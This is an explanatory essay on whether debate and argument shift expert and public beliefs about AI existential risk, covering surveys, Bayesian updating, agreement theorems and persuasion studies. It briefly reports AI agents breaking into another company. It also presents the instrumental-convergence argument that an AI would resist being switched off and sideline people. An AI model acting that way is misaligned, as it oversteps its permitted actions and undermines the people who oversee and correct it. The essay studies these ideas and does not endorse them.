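# Whether Debate and Written Argument Change Minds About AI Risk

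## The disagreement about AI risk and what counts as changing a mind

Specialists in artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether the technology could wipe out humanity. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who writes about AI safety, puts the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe at 99%. Yann LeCun, the former chief AI scientist at Meta, puts it below 1%. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, cites both men to show how far prominent researchers diverge. Both can read the same papers and try the same systems, so it is not obvious what either could say to change the other's mind. People on both sides still try to persuade each other through books, staged debates, forum posts and forecasting tournaments, and in the last few years researchers have started to measure whether this works.

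The claim in dispute is that advanced AI will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of civilization. Researchers ask about different versions of this event, so a "10% risk" means little without knowing which one the respondent had in mind. AI Impacts, a group that has surveyed machine-learning researchers since 2016, asks about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* sets the threshold at the death, within five years, of more than 10% of the people alive. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses a much lower threshold of a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Its 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks a better than 10% chance of reaching that level within five years under business as usual. *How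 Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) reserves "extinction" for the death of every last human, so a disaster that killed billions but left survivors would not count.

### The two cases

The concerned (people who give such a catastrophe a high probability) start from the way developers make modern AI. Engineers train a large neural network instead of writing out its behavior, and nobody can yet inspect the result and tell what its goals are. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) build their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on this. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* summarizes their argument that nothing stops AI at the human level, and that the goals engineers specify in training will not be the ones that matter once a system can rewrite itself. Safety researchers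 add an argument they call instrumental convergence, which holds that staying switched on will help an agent reach its final goal, whatever that is, so a far more capable system could push people aside without any malice. In the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), David Krueger, who heads the nonprofit Evitable, describes a version that needs no self-rewriting machine, in which people hand over more and more power as AI automates the economy. The concerned can also point to events, such as the roughly 700 AI agents at OpenAI that broke into another company in the summer of 2026.

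Skeptics (people who give it a low probability) doubt several links in that chain. Many regard AI as a tool that has no drives of its own and that its owners can switch off. Many also doubt that present methods lead to the kind of system the argument needs. In an October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers by the news site Cybernews, 52.4% thought human-level general AI would take a fundamental breakthrough, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. A disaster might also stop short of extinction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that a process able to wreck the world's institutions would still need some further mechanism to reach every survivor, and some of the Forecasting Research Institute's forecasters expected warning events to trigger protective rules before the death toll reached a tenth of humanity. Some skeptics think the fear does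 harm, because it distracts from present harms and invites rules that favor the largest companies. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), LeCun calls centralized control of AI the biggest danger.

### Who argues, and what they believe

Machine-learning researchers build AI systems, but most of them don't specialize in catastrophic risk. Safety researchers work on keeping AI under human control, often inside the companies that make it. Superforecasters are generalists from outside the field with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts, and in a 2022 tournament they disagreed sharply with domain experts about AI. Forum writers, some of whom don't work in AI, have produced much of the long-form argument. Members of the public vote, but mostly watch the debate without taking part.

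The best data on this disagreement come from surveys of machine-learning researchers. AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 but didn't publish it until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the median respondent put the probability of extinction or similar disempowerment at 10%, and that the mean was 18.3%. Across three wordings of the question, 51% of researchers gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* notes that the 25th percentile was 1% and the 75th was 25%, a 25-fold range within the middle half of respondents.

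These figures need some care. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 replies, about 10%, of which it analyzed 1,580. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, since those companies now publish less in the venues from which AI Impacts drew its list. The answers also depended heavily on wording. In the same survey, researchers saw a 50% chance of machines outdoing people at every task by 2042, but they put the same chance of automating every occupation at 2098. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to the framing of the extinction question in the previous round, and the 56-year gap on a related question makes such objections hard to dismiss.

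*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes the previous round, which surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023. The 1,321 who answered the general wording gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, which Kestin and Soares (2026) use as their benchmark in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. The median doubled in about a year, but the mean rose by only two points. AI Impacts' *FAQ* also gives the 2023 medians as 5% or 10% depending on the wording, so the jump is probably smaller than it looks. The split between professions is also old. When Müller and Bostrom polled 550 people in 2012–2014, those in speculative fields such as the philosophy of AI put the chance of an existential catastrophe at around 20%, while technical researchers put it at around 7%, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*.

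Answers vary just as widely in newer, smaller polls. In November 2026 the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the chance of extinction or a comparable loss of control by 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors at Chalmers gave answers of 60–80%, while others called the evidence for a catastrophe very weak. A third group said that nobody knows enough to give a number, so an average of the percentages leaves them out.

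Safety researchers have lately given high estimates of AI risk in public, but under different conditions, so averaging them would not make sense. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts extinction within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, says about 50% with no date, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly says 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

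In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel for the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of people. The median expert said 2% by 2100 if AI progress is slow up to 2030, and 10% if it is rapid. Some of the apparent disagreement about danger may therefore be disagreement about how capable AI will become.

Lay opinion is the hardest to interpret. In October 2025, 53% of 1,770 American adults told YouGov that AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' blog post *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). Yet members of the public on the institute's panel put the chance of a far smaller event, an AI accident or attack that kills 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050, at only 35%. (Experts said 62% and superforecasters 70%.) The apparent inconsistency probably arises because people answer a question with verbal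 options quite differently from one that asks for a number, and because the two samples differ.

### Credence, odds and the size of an update

A credence is the probability a person gives to a claim. Her prior is her credence before she sees a piece of evidence, and her update is the change in her credence after she sees it. How much she should update depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

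The arithmetic is simplest in odds. For a probability p,

odds = p / (1 − p)

and the rule for updating is

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

Suppose an incident is three times as probable in a world headed for catastrophe as in one that is not. Someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 10% has odds of 1:9, which the incident raises to 3:9, or 25%. For someone who starts at 1%, the odds rise from 1:99 to 3:99, or about 3%. The two agree on what the incident means, and each has updated correctly, but the gap between them has grown from 9 percentage points to 22. A researcher who counted only percentage points would report that the evidence had increased their disagreement, even though the ratio of their odds stayed at 11.

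The unit also decides which updates look large:

| Credence before | Credence after | Change in points | Odds before | Odds after | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25% | 5 | 0.25 | 0.333 | 1.3 |
| 5% | 10% | 5 | 0.053 | 0.111 | 2.1 |
| 0.1% | 5.1% | 5 | 0.001 | 0.054 | 54 |

The person in the top row needed only weak evidence. The person in the bottom row must have seen evidence that nearly refuted her previous view, or else she never took the 0.1% very seriously.

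Percentage points are still useful for deciding how much to spend on prevention, because 5 extra points add the same expected loss wherever they start. Odds are the right unit for measuring how strongly an argument affected someone, but they are noisy near zero, where a respondent may hardly distinguish 0.1% from 0.5%. Answer options can also hide large changes in odds. The lowest option that Kestin and Soares offered was "under 5%", so their data would not show a respondent moving from 0.1% to 4.9%, which multiplies the odds by about 50.

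### Five meanings of a changed mind

When someone reports that a talk or an essay changed minds, they may mean only that an average moved, which is the easiest change to measure. Kestin, a Harvard physicist, and Soares polled 89 people before and after a talk and conversation at Harvard in which Soares argued for concern about AI risk. The mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, although 54 of the 89 gave the same answer both times. An average can move even when nobody has changed their mind. AI Impacts invited researchers who had published papers in 2023 to take its latest survey, so part of the rise in its median may reflect a change in who answered.

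A group can change its mind without moving closer to another group. The Harvard audience was already far above the 5% median of the 2023 researchers, so its upward move widened the gap. Studying a gap requires measuring both sides. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* did this, and found roughly 20 percentage points between the concerned and the skeptical.

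Argument can also make people more confident in an estimate without changing it. Someone may say 50% before a debate because they have no idea, and 50% afterward because they have weighed the arguments. At Harvard, mean confidence rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale. Kestin and Soares interpret the link between higher confidence and higher estimates as a sign of real belief change, though other interpretations are possible. But if both camps leave a debate more confident in what they already thought, the next debate will probably have less effect.

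People who worry about AI risk can draw opposite conclusions about where to work. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* summarizes interviews with the nonprofit Palisade Research in which two worried researchers explain their choices. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more and stays in his job because he believes his work lowers the risk. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thinks AI development needs real government oversight. The link between worry and behavior looks even weaker among the public. In the YouGov survey, 85% of those who had used chatbots called them at least somewhat helpful.

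Lastly, an argument can move people toward the truth. This sense matters most, and none of the other four requires it. If the real risk is tiny, a talk that raises everyone's estimate has made its audience worse informed. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* explains that the organizers of the 2022 tournament tried to encourage accuracy by rewarding written reasons that improved other people's forecasts.

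### What a good test needs

A good test measures the same people's beliefs before and after they encounter the argument. Without the first measurement, researchers can't tell whether the argument persuaded people or they already agreed, since those who come to hear that AI will kill everyone tend to believe some of it already. The test also needs a comparison group, ideally randomly assigned, that reads or hears something else. Part of any shift may be a demand effect, in which people change their answers to fit what they guess the speaker or researcher wants. The comparison group gives some idea of the size of this effect if the alternative material creates similar pressure. Finally, researchers should ask again weeks or months later, because a change of opinion that lasts only an evening matters little.

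Few studies of AI risk do all of this. Kestin and Soares took before-and-after measurements but had no comparison group or follow-up, and one of them was also the speaker. Field randomly assigned AI experts to different readings, including a magazine article that avoided existential risk, but did not follow up with them. Participants also drop out. About 180 people attended the Harvard event, but only 89 could be matched across both surveys, and nobody knows whether the unconvinced were more likely to leave.

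Testing whether people have moved toward the truth is harder, and better study design only partly helps. If the catastrophe happens, there may be nobody left to score the forecasts, and if it does not, the outcome is usually weak evidence about which forecasts were better. Suppose one forecaster gives a 10% chance of extinction by 2100 and another gives 1%. They assign survival probabilities of 90% and 99%, so survival would favor the second forecaster by a likelihood ratio of only 1.1. Survival would count strongly only against extreme estimates, such as a 99% chance of extinction, which leaves a 1% chance of survival.

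Researchers therefore fall back on questions about the nearer future. One concerns the smaller AI harm event in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey. Experts gave even odds that this event, if it ever happens, will happen by 2035. It is unknown whether skill on such questions carries over to forecasting extinction. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) cites evidence that superforecasters stay accurate over several years of geopolitical questions, but the dispute about AI concerns what will happen over decades.

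## Whether people who share their evidence should end up agreeing

Informed people can argue about AI risk for months and stay far apart, as the forecasters in the 2022 tournament did. Whether this means at least one of them is being stubborn depends on what ideally reasonable people would do in their place. Economists and philosophers have worked on this question since the 1970s, mostly without AI in mind. Their starting point is a proof that lasting disagreement is much harder to justify than most people assume.

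### Aumann's theorem

In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) proved that if two people who update by Bayes' rule have the same prior, and their credences in some claim are common knowledge between them, then those credences are equal. This holds even if they have seen completely different evidence.

For their credences to be common knowledge, Alice and Bob must know each other's credences, know that the other knows, know that the other knows that they know, and so on without end. Aumann's example of why just knowing each other's credences is not enough can be adapted to cards. Someone draws one card from a deck of four, numbered 1 to 4, and the claim is that the card is a 1 or a 4. Alice learns only whether it comes from the lower pair or the upper pair, and Bob learns only whether it is the 4. The card is the 1, so Alice's credence is 1/2 and Bob's is 1/3.

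Alice and Bob can each work out the other's number, yet they still disagree. This is possible because Bob thinks the card might be the 3, and if it were, Alice couldn't tell whether his probability was 1/3 or 1. Now suppose Bob says "one third" aloud and Alice answers "one half", the same as before. Bob learns something from her answer even though it hasn't changed. If the card were the 3, she would have used his statement to rule out the 4 and dropped to zero, so Bob can rule out the 3 and move to 1/2.

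The proof starts with the set of all situations compatible with what is common knowledge between Alice and Bob. Alice's credence is itself common knowledge, so it must be the same number, say 40%, whatever she has seen within that set. Someone with her prior who knew only that the truth lies in the set would therefore also say 40%. By the same reasoning, someone with Bob's prior who knew only that much would give Bob's number. Alice and Bob have the same prior, so Bob's number must be 40% too.

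Most of the premises can be relaxed. Cowen and Hanson (2004), in *Are Disagreements Honest?*, review the later literature and find that Alice and Bob need not be certain of each other's honesty, or of having heard each other correctly. If they assign only a small probability to dishonesty or mishearing, their credences can differ only by a proportionately small amount. They can also be biased, as long as each has a clear-headed part that allows for errors in the rest of the mind, as a good chief executive does with reports from unreliable staff.

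The premise of a common prior cannot be relaxed. It requires people to agree on the claim's starting probability and on how probable every possible piece of evidence would be if the claim were true or false. Two researchers who both start at 10% on extinction do not have a common prior if they disagree about what a dangerous AI system would look like in testing. Aumann himself had doubts about this premise. He cited the economist John Harsanyi, who thought that all differences in credence should come from differences in information. Aumann then remarked that people who respect each other do disagree heartily. He thought this might count against Harsanyi's view, or that such people may suspect each other of systematic errors in reasoning.

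### Agreement by exchanging estimates

Aumann's proof assumes that people's credences are already common knowledge and doesn't explain how they become so. In *We Can't Disagree Forever*, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982) showed that two people with a common prior and finitely many possible observations will reach agreement if they keep announcing their current credences and updating on what they hear. This takes finitely many rounds, and they don't have to give any reasons. They can still be learning from each other while their credences stay the same. For any number of rounds, there are cases in which both people repeat the same conflicting credences until the last round, when they agree.

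The number they agree on is not always the one they would have reached by pooling all their evidence, though Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis show that this is rare. A larger practical worry is that a number alone doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. Aumann illustrated this with a coin of unknown bias. Someone who has seen one toss land heads should give the next toss a 2/3 chance of heads, and so should someone who has seen three heads and one tail. If Alice doesn't know how many tosses Bob has seen, she can't immediately tell how much she should adjust her own estimate in response to his. Similarly, someone could state a 50% chance of catastrophe after ten years of study or after one podcast.

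Perhaps the conversation would simply take too long. Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement*, began with this suspicion and found that it was mostly wrong. For Alice and Bob to come within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to exchange on the order of

1 / (δε²)

messages, however much each of them knows. Cowen and Hanson translate this into about a thousand bits for less than a 10% chance of still differing by more than 10 points. That is as much data as 125 typed characters. For 1% and 1 point, the figure is about a million bits.

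Computing each message is harder. Aaronson's procedure for agents with limited computing power takes time that grows exponentially in 1/(δ³ε⁶), which he admits is impractical. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) offers versions that run in polynomial time. In larger groups, the pattern of communication matters too. Crescenzi (2021) finds that rational dialogue always leads to consensus if everyone can reach everyone else, directly or through others, communication is reciprocal, and the dialogue has no length limit. A community that reads its critics but is never read by them would fail the reciprocity condition. Reaching agreement also does not guarantee accuracy. Aaronson set aside the question of whether the shared estimate matches reality, and *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) lists the conditions under which it does as an open problem.

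These models also imply that in an honest conversation between Bayesians with a common prior, each person should expect the other's next estimate to match their own on average. Aaronson imagines Bob giving a 5% chance to useful quantum computers by 2050, and Alice answering that she thinks 90%. Alice should then expect Bob's next estimate to be 90% on average, perhaps a little more or a little less, rather than the 10% or 15% he might offer out of politeness. If she expected less, she would be expecting him to ignore some of the information in her estimate. Hardly anyone who tells a skeptic that AI catastrophe is likely expects the skeptic to move that far, so arguments about AI do not work the way the theorem describes.

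One stalemate doesn't show that somebody was irrational, however. In *Rational Dialogues*, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023) prove that any finite list of alternating estimates could be the start of a perfectly rational conversation, unless one person claims absolute certainty and the other doesn't immediately agree. But if observers can reliably predict, across many conversations, that each skeptic's estimate will stay below the last one he heard, then either the priors differ or people are not making full use of one another's opinions.

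### The arithmetic of shared evidence

Suppose Alice and Bob both start with a 10% credence in an AI catastrophe, or odds of 1:9. Alice then sees evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9, so her odds become 9:9 and she says 50%. Bob sees evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1/3, so his odds become 1:27 and he says about 3.6%.

Suppose Alice and Bob each know the other's starting probability. When Alice says "50%", Bob can work out that her evidence multiplied her odds by 9. When Bob says "3.6%", Alice can work out that his evidence multiplied his odds by 1/3. If the two pieces of evidence are independent given whether the claim is true, their combined effect is to multiply the odds by 3. Both people therefore move from their starting odds of 1:9 to 3:9, or 25%, after a single exchange and without describing their evidence.

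This method differs from averaging their estimates. The average is 26.8%, which is close to 25% only by coincidence. If Bob's evidence had also been worth a factor of 9, he and Alice would both have said 50%, and learning this should have moved them both to 90%. The method also requires their evidence to be independent. If both had read the same report, multiplying their ratios would count it twice, which is a real danger in a field where many people learned the arguments from the same few books and websites.

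If Bob instead starts with a prior of 0.1% and everything else stays the same, pooling all the evidence still leaves Alice at 25%, but Bob's odds are 3:999, or about 0.3%. They know the same things and agree on what each piece of evidence means, so more discussion won't bring them closer unless it brings in new evidence.

People who share only their probabilities can also end up agreeing for a bad reason. If Bob wrongly assumes that Alice shares his 0.1% prior, he will conclude that her evidence raised the odds by a factor of 999, which is what it would take to move her from 0.1% to 50%. He will then move to 25% and agree with her because he has misjudged her evidence. People who state a chance of catastrophe rarely say how likely they thought it was before they looked at any evidence, so listeners can't tell whether an unusual estimate comes from an unusual prior or from unusual evidence.

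Enough shared evidence would eventually bring Alice and Bob together, but they might first move further apart in percentage points:

| Combined likelihood ratio | Alice (prior 10%) | Bob (prior 0.1%) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no evidence) | 10% | 0.1% | 9.9 |
| 3 | 25% | 0.3% | 24.7 |
| 100 | 91.7% | 9.1% | 82.6 |
| 10,000 | 99.9% | 90.9% | 9.0 |

If the evidence they share has a combined likelihood ratio of 100, Alice is nearly sure of catastrophe and Bob still thinks it unlikely. A ratio of 10,000 would mostly bring them into agreement, but it is hard to say what could count as evidence that strong when the catastrophe has not happened yet.

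### Where different priors could come from

Whether Alice and Bob can reasonably stay at 25% and 0.3% therefore depends on whether reasonable people can have different priors. Economists have mostly assumed that they can't. Morris (1995) asked why economists let people have personal tastes but not, in practice, personal probabilities, when the standard theory derives both separately for each decision maker. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) give the assumption of identical priors as one reason to doubt that Aumann's result applies to practical disputes. They observe that people often still disagree about a project after being thoroughly briefed and deliberating together.

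One argument for common priors traces differences in priors back to their causes. If Alice and Bob have different priors, something must have caused the difference, such as a teacher or a choice of career. Before that influence they had the same prior, so the influence was just more evidence. Cowen and Hanson follow this back to conception and argue that human DNA has far too few bits to encode a separate opinion on every topic that people dispute. They suggest that people are instead born with a much simpler tendency to think that they reason better than others. Together with random influences on belief, such as mood or how one first heard of a topic, this tendency can produce an unlimited number of disagreements.

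Cowen and Hanson therefore conclude that most disagreements are dishonest, meaning that they come mainly from people breaking standards of rationality that they apply to others. Most of us criticize a manager who trusts his own judgment over that of better-qualified engineers, yet we each tend to favor our own judgment without much evidence that it is better. Cowen and Hanson also try to estimate how many people are honest in this sense. If one in ten thousand of two billion people were, and each had a hundred long conversations, there should be about a thousand pairs who no longer disagree on any topic where self-flattery matters. They know of none, apart from some cult-like or fan-like relationships.

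This evidence is quite weak. Nobody has systematically looked for such pairs, and Cowen and Hanson call their facts about disagreement "stylized", some of which may be wrong. Their charge also depends on self-favoring priors being the main cause of disagreement. They infer this from how well the explanation fits, without testing it against others. Still, they offer a useful check to both people who worry about AI risk and people who are skeptical of it. Someone who dismisses an opponent as biased by money, fear or group loyalty should ask whether the same test would disqualify people on her own side.

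Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, makes a stricter argument. He asks people to consider how they came to have their prior in the first place. Call a person's beliefs about that process her pre-prior, q. Hanson requires that her actual prior, p, be what she would get by updating q on the fact that she and others ended up with the priors they have:

q(event | everyone's priors) = p(event)

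This has the strange consequence that, once Alice's own prior is given, nobody else's prior can tell her anything about the event. Hanson's example is two astronomers who know the same data but disagree about whether the universe is finite. Each has to believe that his own prior would have been different if the universe had been different, and that the other's prior is related to the universe's size only insofar as it varies with his own. Neither can accept that nature was equally likely to have swapped their priors whatever the size of the universe, because if they did, they would have to have the same prior.

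Suppose Bob gives AI catastrophe a prior of 0.1% because he inherited a cheerful temperament. To keep that prior under Hanson's rule, he would have to believe that he would have inherited a gloomier temperament if AI had been more dangerous. That is absurd, and the same goes for a prior of 50% that comes from an anxious temperament. An engineer whose low estimate comes from years of watching software fail in mundane ways is in a better position, because Hanson would count her experience as information that she could describe for others to weigh.

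Aaronson drew the opposite lesson from his own result. Since neither the length of the conversation nor the computation is a major barrier to agreement, he traced the remaining disagreement to the idea of a common prior, which he called "fundamentally misguided". He doubts that exactly one prior is rational, though he doesn't think they all are. In his view, a person can calculate what she would believe with someone else's prior without being obliged to adopt it. *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* is sympathetic to Hanson's argument but still calls it "not clearly right". The argument seems strongest against priors that people cannot explain at all. It has less force in the AI dispute, where most people have reasons for their priors but disagree about how good those reasons are.

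### When the same evidence drives people apart

So far Alice and Bob have agreed about what each observation means. If they disagree about that, shared evidence can push them in opposite directions. In the version where they both ended at 25%, for example, they might then hear of an incident like the one in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company.

Alice thinks such an incident has a 60% chance in a world headed for catastrophe and a 30% chance in a safe one, because it shows that developers have lost control. Her likelihood ratio is 2, so she moves from 25% to 40%. Bob puts the chances at 30% and 60% instead. He thinks visible incidents lead to strict rules, and that in worlds headed for catastrophe the danger tends to stay hidden until it is too late. His likelihood ratio is 1/2, so he moves from 25% to about 14%. Both followed Bayes' rule exactly, but they started with the same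 estimate and now differ by about 26 points after the same news.

Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, study polarization, a related case in which people start with opposing beliefs and both strengthen them after seeing the same data. They use Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how hypotheses and evidence depend on one another. They also identify cases in which both sides should weaken their beliefs. In earlier simulations by the same researchers, reported in *Bayesian Belief Polarization*, polarization was "relatively common" within the class of models they considered. These results show that polarization can be rational, but give little indication of how often it is rational in people, who may simply be interpreting the evidence to suit themselves.

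Alice and Bob's disagreement has shifted to whether governments and companies respond to warnings. If they looked into how institutions behaved after earlier accidents, they might interpret the next incident the same way. This kind of polarization is therefore less hopeless than the gap between 25% and 0.3%, provided they notice what they actually disagree about.

Beforehand, Alice could not have expected that learning whether an incident had happened would raise her credence on average. Hearing of no incident would have lowered it to 16%, and the two possible results, weighted by their probabilities, average to 25%. Dorst points out in *Rational Polarization* that standard Bayesian assumptions imply this for everyone, whatever their background beliefs. If a person can predict that a year of reading skeptical blogs will make her more skeptical, she should already be more skeptical. Yet people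 can often predict how their social circle will change their views.

Dorst argues that even predictable polarization can be rational, but his argument requires giving up those standard assumptions. It depends on ambiguous evidence, where a person is unsure what the rational response is. Suppose a skeptic searches an argument for AI catastrophe for a flaw. If he finds one, he knows to trust the argument less. If he doesn't, the argument might be sound or he might not have looked hard enough, so he moves only a little in its favor. Each search can make him more accurate on average, but a long series of searches aimed at one side's arguments will predictably push him away from that side. A concerned reader who looks for flaws only in skeptical essays will drift the other way. Anyone who suspects this is happening can search her own side's arguments just as hard, which is a more realistic remedy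 than exchanging estimates.

Conversation can also raise a person's credence when the other side says nothing new. *Deliberation and confidence change* (Heinzelmann and Hartmann, 2022) models someone who endorses a claim, expects serious objections and hears none. Under the paper's assumptions, she should become more confident both in the claim and in her own reliability. The more strongly she expected objections, the more their absence should raise her confidence in the claim. Suppose her credence would be 50% if she heard objections and 90% if she didn't. If she thought objections 80% likely, her credence starts at 58% and rises 32 points when none come. If she is talking to an ally who she thought was only 10% likely to object, it starts at 86% and rises just 4 points. (These figures leave out the separate effect of her having endorsed the claim.) Hearing no objections from a well-informed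 critic should therefore raise her confidence much more than hearing none in a friendly discussion within her own camp.

### Peers who disagree

Philosophers have also asked what you should do after learning that an epistemic peer disagrees with you. A peer is roughly someone whose evidence and judgment on the question are as good as yours. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a sister who remembers the childhood piano being in a different room from the one you remember. She lived in the same house and her memory is as good as yours, so it is unclear what entitles you to stick with your version.

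Adam Elga and David Christensen think you should move your opinion toward that of a peer who disagrees with you, which Elga named the equal weight view. In Christensen's best-known case, two friends work out each person's share of a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 and the other $45. If they have been equally reliable in the past, each should become much less sure of her own figure and take the other's about as seriously. Neither can dismiss the other's figure by insisting that her own is right, because that assumes the very thing they disagree about.

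Thomas Kelly objects that the equal weight view makes the original evidence nearly irrelevant. Suppose the evidence supports a credence of 20%. Alice reads it correctly, and Bob misreads it and says 80%. If both move to 50%, Alice has given up the right answer because Bob made a mistake, and Bob's belief now looks as reasonable as hers. Christensen replies that moving to 50% is the right response only to the disagreement itself. Bob still misread the original evidence, so his overall belief is not fully rational even after he moves. Critics have also pointed out that philosophers disagree about the equal weight view, so by its own standard its defenders should be much less confident in it. Elga exempts the view from its own advice, arguing that no fundamental rule for forming beliefs can consistently recommend abandoning itself, though many philosophers find this exemption too convenient.

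Kelly at first defended keeping one's own reading of the evidence if that reading was correct, and later held that a peer's opinion counts as some evidence alongside the original evidence. Alice and Bob, however, each feel that they are the one who read it correctly. Elga adds that someone who always stood firm could use a string of disagreements to convince herself that she was the better judge, without checking her answers against anything else. Kelly replies that a bad reasoner's mistaken confidence doesn't take away a good reasoner's justification, just as a dreamer's belief that he is awake gives people who really are awake no reason to doubt that they are. That may be right about who is justified, but it gives Alice and Bob little help in deciding which of them should change their view.

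### Whether the two sides are peers

Neither the piano example nor the restaurant bill example fits the AI dispute very well, because the participants have different evidence. Researchers at the leading companies see systems and test results before anyone else, while superforecasters have the better-documented record of judgment. No one can check whether either advantage makes people more accurate about AI risk.

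Elga's definition of a peer makes the problem worse. He counts Bob as Alice's peer if she thinks the two of them would be equally likely to be wrong if they disagreed. He argues that people in messy disputes usually disagree about many related questions too. People who worry about AI risk and people who are skeptical of it disagree about whether AI systems will have goals, how fast the systems will improve and whether governments will react in time. Alice thinks Bob is wrong about most of these questions, so she doesn't regard him as a peer and doesn't need to move toward his view. Bob can reason the same way about her.

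This would make it too easy for each side to avoid taking the other's view seriously. Christensen thinks a person should judge an opponent's reliability on grounds independent of the reasoning in dispute. By that standard, Alice cannot judge Bob less reliable just because of his views on related questions. Christensen does allow exceptions for absurd answers. If one friend at the restaurant says that each person's share is $450, more than the whole bill, the other can dismiss the figure. Some skeptics dismiss a 99% chance of catastrophe in the same way, and some of the concerned dismiss an estimate of nearly zero. But the $450 figure fails a check that both friends would accept, and the two sides in the AI dispute share no such check.

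Cowen and Hanson list some proposed signs that a person may be deceiving herself, including self-interest, emotional arousal and an unwillingness to consider contrary arguments, but they warn that people can pick whichever signs make their opponents look worst. Counting the people on each side is also unreliable, because a hundred people who formed their views from the same essays provide much less than a hundred independent opinions, and because people who already fear AI are more likely to go into safety research.

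The best candidates for peers are people within the same profession. The middle half of estimates from machine-learning researchers in AI Impacts' latest survey ranged from 1% to 25%, though many of the researchers have similar training and access to much the same published work. If two such researchers, one at 1% and the other at 25%, know of no independent reason to trust either of them more, it is hard to see how both could justify keeping their estimates. If they agreed to meet halfway, they would still have to decide how to calculate the midpoint. The average of 1% and 25% is 13%, but the midpoint on a scale of odds (the geometric mean of 1:99 and 1:3) is about 5.5%.

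## What experiments on other subjects show about argument and belief

Psychologists and political scientists have measured how people respond to arguments against their views, mostly on politics and conspiracy theories. Their experiments give a baseline for how much an argument usually changes someone's mind. The early results were discouraging, but later ones have mostly been less so.

### Biased reading and the backfire effect

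In *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (1979), Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper recruited 48 students, half of them for the death penalty and half against it. Every student read about two studies, one suggesting that executions deter murder and one suggesting that they don't. The researchers had invented both, and they swapped the methods so that neither result always came with the better design. Students on each side found the study that agreed with them more convincing and criticized the other. Psychologists call this biased assimilation. Both groups also said that they held their original view more strongly after reading the mixed evidence.

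That last result is weaker than it sounds, because Lord and his colleagues asked the students how much their views had changed instead of comparing their answers before and after. A student who has just criticized one study and praised the other may report a shift that a direct comparison would not show. Readers can also judge a study too harshly and still move slightly toward its conclusion.

In *When Corrections Fail* (2010), Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported that conservatives who read a correction saying Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction became more likely to believe that it had them. This became known as the backfire effect. If it were common, arguing with skeptics about AI risk would tend to make them more skeptical. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested for it in *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), with more than 10,000 participants and 52 issues, and concluded that none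 of their corrections reliably produced it.

Researchers disagree about how well corrections work, partly because they define failure differently. A 2023 meta-analysis by Chan and Albarracín pooled 245 effects from 75 studies and concluded that attempts to debunk false claims about science had, on average, not succeeded. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*. According to *Reply to corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2026), the meta-analysis compared the amount of correction with the amount of false belief that remained. A score of zero therefore means the two were equal, so readers could still have moved a long way toward the truth. By the same measure, a correction can count as a "backfire" even when everyone moved toward the truth, if they didn't move far enough. For estimates of AI risk, how far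 readers moved is the more useful measure.

### Moving in parallel

Coppock (2016) ran 20 experiments on persuasive political messages and found that people moved slightly toward the information they received, and that most of the changes lasted at least 10 days. No subgroup moved the other way, whether he divided people by demographics, prior attitude or both. *Persuasion in Parallel* (Coppock, 2022) generalizes this, claiming that partisans on opposite sides update their views roughly in parallel.

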